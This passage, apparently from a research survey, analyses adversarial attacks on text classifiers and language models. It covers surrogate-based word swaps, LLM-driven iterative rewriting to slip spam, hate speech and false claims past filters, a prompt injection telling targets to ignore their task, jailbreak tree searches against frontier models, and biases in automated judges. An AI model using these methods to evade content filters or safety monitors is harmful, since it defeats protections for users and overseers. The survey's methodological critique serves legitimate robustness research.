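In a second comparison, Singh and colleagues found that neutral rewrites did little harm to accuracy, whereas sensational and emotional ones cut it to between 58% and 83% of its original value. Sensational wording may make every article look fake, which would help someone trying to discredit real news but not someone trying to get fake news past a detector. Earlier findings collected by *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) conflict. Some detectors flagged machine-written text as fake more readily than human-written text, while other work found machine-written text harder to detect. Singh and colleagues used one generator for all their rewrites, and they note that the sensational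 ones might have hurt the models on any task, not only on fake news.

A fixed edit can also isolate the feature of a text that causes errors, which a free rewrite of the whole text cannot do. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a test of measurement rather than an attack, Yue and Vance (2026) studied 1.25 million news comments labelled by human raters. Claude Haiku 5.5 called 12% of the harmless comments without the word "you" toxic, but 51% of those that used it four or more times, compared with 6% and 10% for a single human rater. People address each other more often deep in a conversation, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising in deeper replies, while the human labels showed no such rise. Changing only "you" to third-person pronouns removed two thirds of the false rise.

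Fact-checking systems are harder to fool by style alone, because they search for evidence before giving a verdict. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems on 500 political claims. In one version of the attack, GPT-4o sampled up to ten rewrites of each claim from fixed instructions. The success rate per claim was 14.55%, 20.11% and 35.92% against three modern systems, and 95.02% against ClaimBuster, an older system that looks for matching words.

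In the full version, a second model revised the instructions after each failure, and the rates against the modern systems rose to 19.95%, 30.35% and 40.34%. With fixed instructions, the rates had been between two thirds and nine tenths as high. Feedback helped most against the system with the 30.35% rate, where it added about ten percentage points.

### A surrogate in place of the target

An attacker can use a surrogate model to measure whether an edit helps without querying the target. This works only to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes.

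Na, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Q-FAKER*, designed an attack that produces one text per item and sends it once. They add a single layer to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to make a surrogate classifier for the target's task. They train only this layer, on a different dataset from the target's. If the target learned to recognise spam from one collection of emails, for example, the surrogate learns from another.

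GPT-2 then replaces the second half of the original text. Before GPT-2 chooses each word, the program calculates which change to its internal state would push the surrogate towards the wrong label, and shifts the state in that direction. To keep the text fluent, the program mixes the resulting word probabilities with those of the unmodified GPT-2. The finished text has therefore gone through many rounds of optimisation, none of which used the target.

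The targets were eight classifiers based on BERT, a language model that researchers often train further to label text. Each was trained on a different dataset and tested on 1,000 texts from it. The attack succeeded on 54.6% and 43.3% of items in two datasets for detecting sensitive company or personal information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% in two spam datasets. Length may explain part of this gap. The texts with sensitive information averaged under 30 words, while the spam emails averaged more than 300, so the untouched first half of a spam email may have been enough to identify it as spam.

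Na and colleagues compared this with five older attacks that read the target's output and could query it up to ten times per text. None of the five succeeded on more than 3.4% of items in these four datasets. Their success rates fell towards zero as the query limit dropped from 20 to one.

The experiment shows which method works when queries are scarce, but not that feedback is less useful than a surrogate. The older attacks were designed for far more queries, and the experiment does not show what they could achieve with their normal number. TextFooler, for instance, tests words one at a time, so it would use up ten queries long before it had examined a 300-word email.

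The generated texts also fooled some larger models. On a dataset of hateful and offensive language, the success rate was 42.5% to 43.9% against three models with seven to nine billion parameters, but 8.8% against a fourth, DeepSeek-7B. On spam emails, it ranged from 2.9% to 13.0%.

A single surrogate may have weaknesses that the target lacks, so *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines four surrogates of different designs. A search algorithm, rather than a language model, writes the attacks by replacing words with synonyms, without feedback from the target.

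The algorithm first selects several contrasting ways to weight the four surrogates, since the attacker doesn't know which one most resembles the target. For each weighting, it finds the words that matter most to the surrogates' combined prediction and replaces them with the synonyms that most lower confidence in the correct label. It changes more words than the rules allow, then restores the least useful changes until the text is close enough to the original. This reduces the damage from a poor first guess about which words matter.

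The result is a pool of candidates for each text. The algorithm ranks them by making small further changes to each one and checking whether the surrogates' confidence stays low. A candidate that works only with one exact wording is less likely to work on another model. The attacker sends the best ten candidates to the target and counts the attack as a success if any of them changes the classification.

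In the experiments, the target classifiers labelled film and restaurant reviews as positive or negative and sorted news reports by topic. The table gives the share of correctly classified texts on which each attack succeeded against BERT. The last two columns show the best result among two earlier surrogate-based attacks and the best among six attacks that query the target.

| Dataset | SEP-Attack, 10 tries | Best earlier surrogate attack, 10 tries | Best query-based attack, 100 queries |
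|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 70.2% | 38.0% | 63.1% |
| News topics | 58.8% | 22.4% | 40.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.0% | 42.7% | 45.9% |
| Long film reviews | 99.1% | 37.4% | 45.4% |

These success rates are for ten prepared texts, so they overstate what an attacker could expect from one message. The advantage over query-based attacks was again measured under a tight query limit, although 100 queries is more generous than ten.

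The improvement over earlier surrogate attacks seems to come mainly from how the algorithm searches for replacements. On news topics, using random weights instead of contrasting ones lowered the rate by only 1.5 points, and dropping the ranking step lowered it by 0.4. For Yelp, Liu and colleagues report the full attack's rate as 93.0% in three places but as 99.1% in the test of its components, so the ranking step added either 0.3 or 6.4 points, depending on which figure is used.

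The attack also succeeded less often on targets that had less in common with the surrogates. Against commercial sentiment services, its success rate on Yelp reviews was 64.1% for Alibaba Cloud and 75.3% for Google Cloud, while the best query-based attacks reached 59.8% and 37.1%, respectively. This test used only 100 reviews, so the lead on Alibaba, about four reviews, could be due to chance. The lead on Google is too large for that. Against three general-purpose language models, including GPT-3.5, the rate was 64.4% to 72.9% on Yelp reviews and 32.3% to 41.6% on news topics.

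Attacks developed on a poorly matched surrogate can fail almost completely. Bethany and colleagues also ran four older word-swapping attacks on their fact-checking systems, using a classifier trained on political claims as the surrogate. These attacks succeeded on at most 3.90% of claims against the modern systems. The surrogate classified claims by their wording alone, whereas the target systems searched for evidence and compared each claim with it.

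The researchers caution that their own attack had direct access to the targets, while the older attacks did not. They also limited the older attacks to ten queries. That limit is realistic for someone else's system, but an attacker can query a surrogate as often as computing time allows. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well attacks developed on surrogates could work against fact-checkers.

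### A generator trained on other targets

The feedback can also come earlier, during the generator's training. CT-GAT, an attack published in 2023, trains a language model on adversarial texts that other methods produced against other models. The generator learns which edits succeed and applies similar ones to new texts. In the version that Na and colleagues tested, the generator had 406 million parameters and was trained on about 1.5 million examples. Training Q-Faker's surrogate took about 200,000 ordinary labelled texts and adjusted roughly a thousand parameters.

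Na and colleagues gave CT-GAT up to ten tries per text and Q-Faker one, but CT-GAT still did worse on seven of the eight datasets. On the two sensitive-information datasets, it succeeded on 4.1% and 10.0% of items. It led by about 2.7 points on the dataset of hateful and offensive language, which had been part of its training material. This suggests that such a generator works best on texts similar to those it learned from. CT-GAT's success rate also fell whenever the researchers replaced the standard BERT target with another model, while Q-Faker's mostly stayed level or rose. Na and colleagues developed Q-Faker and retrained CT-GAT themselves for these comparisons.

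### Static and Dynamic Deceptor

By contrast, the attacks by Sultana and colleagues use feedback from the target, including the one called Static Deceptor. Its name refers to the generator's instructions, which stay the same. The generator still receives the result of each attempt and can revise the text for up to eight rounds.

In Dynamic Deceptor, one model explains the target's verdict, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores how close the rewrite is in meaning to the original, from 1 to 10. The rewrite must change the target's label and score at least 6 when Llama-3-70B does the scoring, or 7 when GPT-4o does. In the main experiment, the same model filled all four roles and was also the target, with a different prompt for each role.

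Sultana and colleagues used 300 messages from one spam dataset and 100 items from each of four other datasets. Every item was spam, hateful, toxic or false. They attacked only the items that the target had labelled correctly, trying to make them look harmless or true. The table shows the percentage of these items on which each attack succeeded.

| Target | Type of text | Dynamic Deceptor | Static Deceptor | CombinedAttack | PromptAttack |
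|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | SMS spam | 63.54 | 73.96 | 38.14 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | Hate speech | 98.88 | 89.66 | 100.00 | 1.14 |
| Llama-3-70B | Toxic comments | 86.00 | 60.00 | 44.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | False political claims | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | Other spam | 61.28 | 75.42 | 67.34 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | SMS spam | 51.51 | 25.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | Hate speech | 96.81 | 92.00 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
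| GPT-4o | Toxic comments | 75.00 | 75.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | False political claims | 65.48 | 63.10 | 5.81 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o | Other spam | 47.36 | 44.06 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The extra explanations did not help consistently. On GPT-4o, they doubled the success rate for SMS spam but made little difference for the other types of text. On Llama, the static version did better on both spam datasets, although many of its texts kept only fragments of the original message.

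Some of this success needed no revision. Sultana and colleagues plot Dynamic Deceptor's success rate after each round and describe a "notable" rate "even without any iterations", but they don't state its value. Feedback therefore can't account for all of the final percentages in the table. The first attempts also differed from typical single-pass attacks because, in the main experiment, a copy of the target explained the verdict and wrote the text. This could make it unusually good at guessing what would affect the target's verdict.

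The researchers removed this advantage in a second experiment, in which GPT-4o ran Dynamic Deceptor against Llama-3-70B. Success rates ranged from 47.81% to 93.10%, compared with 61.28% to 100% when Llama attacked itself. GPT-4o also judged similarity more strictly than Llama did, which may partly explain the lower rates. The researchers call this setting "black-box", but Llama still returned a label after every attempt.

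### How a fixed recipe ages

The last column of the table gives the results for PromptAttack, a 2023 method by Xu and colleagues. Its strongest version, which combines nine fixed kinds of edit, had fooled GPT-3.5 on about 48% of sentences. Against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, the same version succeeded on between 0 and 1.15% of items. Each of the ten tests used about 100 texts, and the attack succeeded on one text in each of three tests and on none in the other seven. Sultana and colleagues had removed the filters that limit how far the edits may go, which should have made success easier.

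The drop from 48% to about 1% combines the effect of newer target models with that of texts that are harder to disguise. Xu and colleagues used general language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Sultana and colleagues chose severe toxicity and blatantly false claims because language models classify them reliably, and a clear case takes a larger change to disguise. Running PromptAttack on GPT-3.5 with the 2025 texts would separate the two effects.

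A fixed recipe can also fail on one model but work on another of about the same age. CombinedAttack is a prompt injection, meaning it adds text telling the target to ignore its task. It succeeded on every hateful post and false claim against Llama, but never on more than 5.81% of items against GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's text, and Sultana and colleagues credit this training for the difference.

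Single-pass generation can still work. In 2026, Bethany and colleagues used fixed instructions to have GPT-4o rewrite claims, and the attack succeeded against modern fact-checkers on 15% to 36% of claims within ten tries. Those instructions let GPT-4o restructure the whole claim, whereas PromptAttack prescribes small edits such as typos and synonyms. A low success rate for an old attack may therefore reflect the limits of that attack more than the robustness of the target.

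### Correcting transfer rates for selection

When Sultana and colleagues tested Dynamic Deceptor's successful texts on other classifiers, 68% to 100% fooled the new classifier, depending on the dataset and on which model had produced the texts. These percentages cover only texts that had already fooled the original target, so they are not success rates for attacks without feedback, even though the new classifiers gave none.

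The transfer rates are much too high to use as an attacker's overall success rate, because the researchers transferred only texts that had already fooled one model. An attacker who started with 100 spam messages and found versions of only 50 that fooled the first model would have nothing to send for the other 50, and the transfer rate doesn't count those failures.

A correction has to count every text. Let s be the share of texts that beat the first model, and t the share of those that also beat the second. Let u be the share of the failed texts that would have beaten the second model if someone had sent them. The success rate over all texts is then

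s × t + (1 − s) × u

The published results include s and t but not u. The rate therefore lies between s × t, if none of the failed texts would have worked (u = 0), and s × t + 1 − s, if all of them would have worked (u = 1). The table applies these bounds to the texts that GPT-4o wrote.

| Type of text | Beat GPT-4o (s) | Of those, also beat the second classifier (t) | Possible rate over all texts |
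|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 86.3% | 44% to 93% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 100% | 97% to 100% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 68.5% | 51% to 76% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 72.0% | 47% to 82% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 99.3% | 47% to almost 100% |

The correction hardly matters for hate speech, because nearly every text had fooled GPT-4o, but the uncertainty for spam is large. The true rates are probably below t, since a text that failed to fool one classifier is usually less likely to fool another. If so, the rate for SMS spam would be between 44% and 86%.

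Measuring u would take little work. GPT-4o had resisted the attack on about 48 SMS messages, and the researchers could have sent the final version of each to the second classifier. If 30% of those versions had fooled it, the overall rate would be 0.515 × 0.863 + 0.485 × 0.30, or about 59%. Some attacks had failed only because the text's meaning had changed too much, so a correct count would include only versions that also passed the similarity check.

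The results also need to be corrected for the second classifier's ordinary mistakes. The second spam classifier labelled only 90.16% of the unaltered SMS messages correctly, so some apparent transfers may be messages it would have missed anyway. Leaving those messages out of both the successes and the total would solve this.

Q-Faker and SEP-Attack avoid the selection problem because they send texts to the target whether or not those texts fooled the surrogate. Their reported rates therefore include the failures.

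Even a fully corrected transfer rate for Dynamic Deceptor would not apply to text generated in a single pass, because the texts went through up to eight rounds of feedback from the first model. To estimate a single-pass rate from the same experiment, the researchers would have to test the second classifier on the first draft of every text, including drafts that failed against the first model.

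## Whether the generated text is still a valid attack

Most of the attack success rates against classifiers in the previous section measure how often a rewrite changed the target's output. The new output is an error only if the correct label stayed the same. If a generator turns an insult into polite criticism, a hate-speech filter should let the new text through, so counting this as a successful attack treats a correct decision as a robustness failure.

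Tests usually count an attack as successful when the target's verdict on the rewrite differs from the correct verdict on the original text, because the dataset supplies that verdict. But the target has made a mistake only when its verdict differs from the correct verdict on the rewrite. The two criteria match if the rewrite has the same correct verdict as the original, which someone has to check for each text. Without that check, when rewriting has made a harmful text harmless, the test counts a filter as fooled if it correctly allows the text and as robust if it wrongly blocks it.

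The rewrite must also serve the attacker's purpose. A spam message that has lost its link and phone number may still count as spam, but the recipient has no way to respond.

### What inspection of the Deceptor texts found

Sultana and colleagues read some of the texts that their two attacks had produced and found that the rewrites had drifted from the originals in several ways. For example, hateful posts and toxic comments had become less aggressive. One reason, shown in their published examples from Dynamic Deceptor, is that a model instructed the generator to keep the meaning but remove the offensive language. The rewrite of a post that rated a person on a scale of one to ten kept the rating but dropped a slur. A furious comment to a Wikipedia editor became a firm complaint without any swearing. Both rewrites are mild enough that a filter could reasonably pass them.

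The researchers also point out that toxicity classifiers react strongly to slang. One classifier gave a score of 0.966 out of 1 to a sentence that advised against using a slur. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore show a real weakness, where the target relied on particular words and missed abuse written without them. Others may be correct because the text was no longer abusive. The success rates of 92% and 97% for hate speech against GPT-4o don't distinguish between these two cases.

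In the spam messages, the generator often replaced links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. Sultana and colleagues note that a real attacker could put these details back by hand. But the restored message would need to be tested separately, because it would differ from the one the target let through, and a spam filter may flag messages for the very links that were restored.

The similarity checker, Llama-3-70B, also gave high scores to the many Static Deceptor spam texts that kept only fragments of the original messages. When rewriting false political claims, the generator sometimes invented a fictional scenario, and the checker accepted that too. Smaller changes can also matter. One claim held a congressman responsible for a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company, but the rewrite said only that he had supported it, so the original claim's label doesn't settle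 whether the rewrite is false.

Sultana and colleagues don't report how many texts had these faults, so readers can't correct the success rates. If a share v of the successful texts are valid, the true success rate is the measured rate multiplied by v. For example, if the measured rate is 97% and half of the successful texts are valid, the true rate is about 48%. People could estimate v by labeling a random sample of the successful texts.

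### Checking the texts

Similarity scores are the easiest check to run. BERTScore compares the numerical representations that a language model assigns to the words of two texts, and sentence encoders do the same for whole sentences. Sultana and colleagues tried both on two sentences with opposite meanings, one describing a project as a complete success and the other as a complete failure. The pair scored 0.96 on BERTScore and 0.82 on the sentence encoder, where 1 means identical. A spam message and a longer rewrite that still asked the reader to call the same number scored only 0.83 and 0.29, so no threshold on either measure could accept the spam rewrite and reject the sentence with the opposite meaning.

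GPT-4o gave the opposite sentences 1 out of 10, so a language model can be a better checker. But it requires another model call for every version of a text, and the result depends on the threshold. Raising the required score from 5 to 7 reduced Dynamic Deceptor's success rate against Llama on SMS spam from 63% to 41%. A general similarity score can also be high when a rewrite keeps nearly all of a sentence's meaning but loses the one feature that matters, such as an insult. A more direct check would be to show people only the rewrite and ask them to label it.

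Human review can catch such changes, but it is slow and expensive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, used human labels for 6,642 chatbot replies. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired people, screened with a ten-question quiz, to label the rest. The labels cover only replies that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so they can't show how many successful attacks the judge missed. Most attacks fail, and one made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so labelling the unflagged replies would have used up the budget on obvious refusals.

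A neutral control version of each item separates the effect of the attack from errors that the target makes anyway. In the game study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly skipped the dice roll for 9.9% of the plain statements and 27.5% of those with bad reasoning. GPT-4.1 did so for 5.0% and 32.1%. The persuasive wording thus raised the error rate by about 18 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for GPT-4.1. The control requires only one extra text per scene, but it doesn't show whether the persuasive version still calls for a roll, because a detail the player adds could make the action safe. The study relied on human reviewers to check this.

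When the target is a chatbot, researchers can instead judge its final reply against the original goal. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested monitors meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request once. Because rewriting could make a request harmless, the researchers counted a success only if the monitor missed the rewritten request and the reply to it was harmful. Another model judged whether the reply was at least as harmful as the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

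This check catches a rewrite that no longer serves its purpose, even if the wording looks similar. But it needs extra model calls and a model without safety training, which few outsiders have for a leading system. It also doesn't work for attacks on a spam filter, which returns only a label, so there are no replies to compare. The model that compares the replies can also make mistakes.

### How judge errors bias a success rate

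Suppose that a share α of all attempts truly succeed. The judge correctly marks some of these as successes, and that fraction is its true-positive rate, TPR. It also wrongly marks some of the failed attempts as successes, and that fraction is its false-positive rate, FPR. True successes make up α of the attempts and failures make up 1 − α, so the expected measured rate, as Chouldechova and colleagues write it, is

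expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they often are in single-pass tests. If the true success rate is 1%, and the judge detects 90% of successes but also counts 5% of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.85%. This is almost six times the true rate, and about 85% of the apparent successes are false positives.

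Two equally robust targets can also appear to differ in robustness. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attempts against each target succeed and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.76 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.16 for the first target, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. The table shows the result for 1,000 attempts against each.

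| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 500 | 500 |
| True successes that the judge marks as successes | 380 | 450 |
| Failures that the judge marks as successes | 80 | 150 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Replies judged correctly | 800 | 800 |

More attempts would only make the false difference look more certain. Using the same judge for both targets doesn't prevent the problem either, because the judge's error rates depend on how each target writes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a published attack that was scored by two judges. Its success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge. The two judges ranked the models in opposite orders, so at least one ranking is wrong.

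If researchers know both error rates for a target, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This requires human labels for a sample of flagged and unflagged replies from each target, and from each attack if the attacks produce different kinds of reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. The result, TPR·α, excludes false positives but is still too low if the judge misses successes. In one of the study's comparisons, a repeated-sampling attack, in which each extra sample adds another chance of a false positive, had the highest measured rate but the lowest corrected rate.

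### How much stricter judging removes

The red-team study of Anthropic's models cited earlier, Nicola Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), shows how much a success rate can depend on the judge. Franco used one model to score replies during the attacks, then sent every flagged success to a panel of five models from different companies. A success counted only if at least four of them classified the reply as harmful. The table gives the share of flagged successes that the panel confirmed.

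| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass persuasion | 55.2% | 54.1% | 71.8% |
| Tree search with feedback | 54.4% | 59.9% | 93.8% |
| Iterative refinement of one prompt | 15.5% | 29.6% | not run |

For iterative refinement against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 333 successes in 4,346 attempts, or 7.7%. The confirmation rate implies that the first scorer had flagged about 2,150 attempts, or 49%. By the same calculation, it had flagged about 16% of the tree-search attempts, and the panel confirmed roughly half of those. Judged by the first scorer alone, refinement would have looked three times as successful as tree search, although the confirmed rates were nearly equal.

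False positives may also have added up in iterative refinement, which ran eight parallel streams of up to 12 rounds each and stopped early when the scorer reported a success. Single-pass persuasion has no such loop, but the panel still rejected almost half of its flagged successes against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The 93.8% for Fable 5.1 isn't directly comparable with the other tree-search figures because a different model did the first scoring in that test.

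The number of votes required also affected the ranking of the targets. The table combines single-pass persuasion and tree search.

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule, but the model with the highest rate changed from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 as the rule became stricter. Franco argues that using the same panel for every target preserves the gaps between their rates. The formula above shows that this is true only if the panel's error rates are also the same for every target, and the change in which model ranked highest is a reason to doubt that they are. The unanimous rule depends heavily on one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which called 20% of the flagged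 replies harmful, compared with 58% to 67% for the other four.

A panel of judges can remove false positives but can't recover successes that the first scorer missed, because those replies are never passed to it. The judges can also make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four judges agreed almost unanimously about the replies to several kinds of request, but their verdicts didn't match the human labels. When three of the judges were wrong about a reply, the fourth was usually wrong too.

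That study also found that a single judge can produce many false positives. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies flagged by the first judge harmful, or 22%. This share depends on the mix of attacks, models and requests, so it is not a general estimate of the judge's precision. The four other judges did little better than guessing on a subset of the flagged replies with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Because the first judge had flagged every reply in it, the subset left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right.

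People also misjudge replies, especially if they read only the start. In about a fifth of the confirmed successes that Franco sampled from single-pass persuasion against Fable 5.1, the reply opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing. Most of these replies then supplied what the request asked for. Franco did not have people check the panel's verdicts on a large scale.

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat attempts that get no reply, since an empty reply can never count as harmful. In the combined test, Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. The success rates over all tree-search attempts were 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.5% for Opus 4.8, but among the attempts that received a reply, they were 9.7% and 10.1%. The rate over all attempts is still meaningful, because declining to answer can be a good defence, but it doesn't measure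 how easily a model fails once it engages with a request.

### Goals that would not break the rules

A test whose original requests are harmless can't show that an attack worked, even if the rewrites are valid and the judge is accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues reused 160 requests from the comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, ten in each of 16 categories of supposedly forbidden use. Between 31% and 52% of these requests, depending on the model, counted as successes before any attack. Some were ordinary questions, such as how an adult website's subscription model works.

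Chouldechova and colleagues checked each of the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that had probably been in force at the time. They found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not in two. The other seven were borderline. Many only asked whether a model *could* produce campaign material, so a model could truthfully say yes and ask for details.

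The original comparison reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Most of those successes may have been acceptable answers. In the sample replies that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed, Llama 3 refused the only request that would clearly have broken the policy. The audit covers ten requests in one category, so it doesn't show how often acceptable answers are counted as successful attacks elsewhere.

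### When the generator refuses or dilutes the task

The generator is usually a language model with its own safety training, so it may refuse to write an attack or write a milder one than instructed. An iterative attack can improve on a weak text in later attempts, but in single-pass generation the target receives only that text.

Let g be the share of goals for which the generator writes a faithful attack, and r the success rate of those attacks. If refusals and diluted texts never count as successes, then

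measured rate = g × r

Suppose that faithful attacks succeed 20% of the time. A generator that writes them for 60% of the goals gives a measured success rate of 12%, and one that writes them for 95% gives 19%. The target is equally robust in both tests but looks safer in the first because the generator wrote faithful attacks for fewer goals.

When the target is a classifier, dilution can instead make an attack look more successful than it is. A softened insult may pass the filter because it is no longer an insult, and a test without a validity check counts that as a success. Sultana and colleagues observed such softening, without asking for it, when they tested paraphrasing as a possible defence. They had a language model paraphrase each successful attack text before the target classified it again. This restored the correct label for 14% to 40% of the spam messages, but for at most 8% of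 the hateful and toxic texts. They explain that language models often neutralise hateful intent when they paraphrase.

The check by Kramár and colleagues keeps diluted requests from counting as successes, but it doesn't correct for the attempts lost to dilution. If Gemini 2.5 Pro makes a request harmless, the reply will be harmless too and the attempt will count as a failure, so the measured success rate will be lower than it would have been with a faithful rewrite.

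Franco tried to avoid the problem by using openly available models whose refusal behaviour had been removed. This should greatly reduce refusals, but such a model can still misunderstand the goal or leave out an important part. Researchers can measure the remaining failures by recording refusals and having people check a sample of the texts before sending any to a target. They can then report the success rate over all goals alongside the rate for faithful texts only. The second rate has its own bias if the generator mainly refuses the most harmful goals, because the faithful texts then cover an easier or harder set of goals than the researchers meant to test.

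## Single-pass and iterative attacks on the same targets

Iterative attacks usually have higher published success rates than single-pass attacks on the same target, for three possible reasons. An iterative attack sends more messages, so it has more chances to succeed. The attacker can compare the replies and keep the message that worked best. Later messages may also be better than the first, because the generator has seen how the target responded. Only the third reason requires the generator to learn from feedback, since someone who draws ten independent texts for a goal also gets ten chances and can score the replies to find the best text.

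To separate revision from repetition, let p be the probability that one single-pass text works on a goal. Let h_t be the probability that message number t of an iterative attack works after all the earlier ones have failed. After T messages, the chance of at least one success is

independent draws: 1 − (1 − p)^T

iterative attack: 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_T)

If both attacks use the same instructions for the first message, h_1 equals p, and feedback helps only if the later values of h_t tend to be above p. Suppose that p is 10%. The chance that at least one of ten independent texts succeeds is then 65%. If feedback raises the chance of each later message to 15%, a ten-message iterative attack succeeds 79% of the time. If the generator instead keeps reworking an idea that the target has rejected, and each later message has only a 5% chance, the attack succeeds 43% of the time. All three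 figures are far above the 10% for a single text, so comparing an iterative attack with one text can't show whether the revisions helped.

### One persuasive rewrite against a tree search

Nicola Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* compares the two kinds of attack on 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, against three of Anthropic's models. In the single-pass attack, the generator rewrote each request once in a persuasive style and saw no reply. The iterative attack was a tree search in which the generator wrote several versions of a request, a scoring model rated the target's replies, and the generator revised the most promising versions. The search ran for three rounds, keeping at most four versions per round and revising each of them three times. Starting from a single prompt, it could send three messages in the first round, nine in the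 second and twelve in the third, for a maximum of 24.

Franco's success rates are shares of attempts. In these two attacks, each attempt was one complete run on one goal, so the rates are also shares of goals. The table gives the rates first for all goals and then only for attempts that drew a reply. Both sets of rates take into account the five-model panel's check of the successes.

| Target | Persuasion, all goals | Tree search, all goals | Persuasion, answered only | Tree search, answered only |
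|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% | 3.07% | 10.13% |
| Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% | 0.69% | 9.74% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% | 9.50% | 12.07% |

Leaving out unanswered attempts nearly removes the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 under tree search, but the three models remain far apart under persuasion. The adjustment also doesn't explain why tree search did better than persuasion on the same target. Tree search was 2.8 times as successful as persuasion against Opus 4.8 before the adjustment and 3.3 times after it. The ratio rose from 12 to 14 for Fable 5 and from 1.15 to 1.27 for Fable 5.1. The unadjusted rates are better for comparing the attacks because they cover the same goals for both. The adjusted rates leave out different goals for each attack, since Franco's figures imply that Fable 5 answered about 61% of the persuasion attempts and 52% of the searches.

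The unequal number of messages could account for much of the gap. If every goal had been equally easy, three independent persuasive rewrites per goal would have succeeded on 8.7% of goals against Opus 4.8, slightly more than the tree search did. Matching the tree search would have taken two rewrites per goal against Fable 5.1 and 13 against Fable 5. These rewrite counts are minimums, because repetition adds less when some goals are much easier than others, as they were here. Persuasion against Opus 4.8 succeeded on 1.0% of intellectual property goals and 7.0% of cybersecurity goals. Franco drew only one rewrite per goal, so the published rates aren't enough to calculate how much repetition would have helped.

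Franco counted successes by the round in which each search first succeeded. The first round accounted for 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. These totals differ from the confirmed counts of 393 and 685, so they allow only a rough comparison with the rates in the table. In a standard tree search, the generator writes the first round before it has seen any reply. The first round against Fable 5 therefore succeeded without feedback on about 3% of goals, compared with 0.42% for persuasion. This difference is roughly half of the gap between the two attacks on Fable 5, and it must come from different instructions or from the chance to send three opening messages instead of one.

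Against Fable 5.1, the first round of tree search succeeded on less than 5% of goals, while a single persuasive rewrite succeeded on 7.63%. Tree search overtook the rewrite only in later rounds. On criminal and economic goals, the rewrite remained more successful, at 15.7% compared with 11.3% for tree search.

Franco concludes from the early successes that further rounds bring an attacker diminishing returns. This fairly describes the effort each success takes, but it doesn't show that the later messages were worse. Suppose that each message has a 50% chance of succeeding on one goal in twenty and no chance on the rest. The first message then succeeds on 2.5% of goals, the second adds 1.25 percentage points and the third about 0.6, although every message is equally good. Independent repetition would therefore also produce diminishing returns, because the easy goals drop out first.

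Fable 5.1 is also hard to compare with the other two targets because Franco changed the generator before testing it. Qwen3-32B wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B wrote those on Fable 5.1. The newer generator also scored the replies during its own tree searches, whereas a separate model scored them in the earlier tests. The small gap between persuasion and search on Fable 5.1 could therefore arise because the target is unusually vulnerable to persuasion, the new generator writes better first attempts, or its scores guide the search less well.

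Franco argues that a stronger generator should have helped both attacks about equally, whereas the success rate for persuasion rose far more than the rate for tree search. But a single-pass attack depends entirely on its first text, while a search can replace a bad one, so a better generator could well help the single-pass attack more. A second argument is stronger because tree search's success rate on child-safety goals fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, and a better generator would not make a target safer. Franco notes that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer generator would settle the matter.

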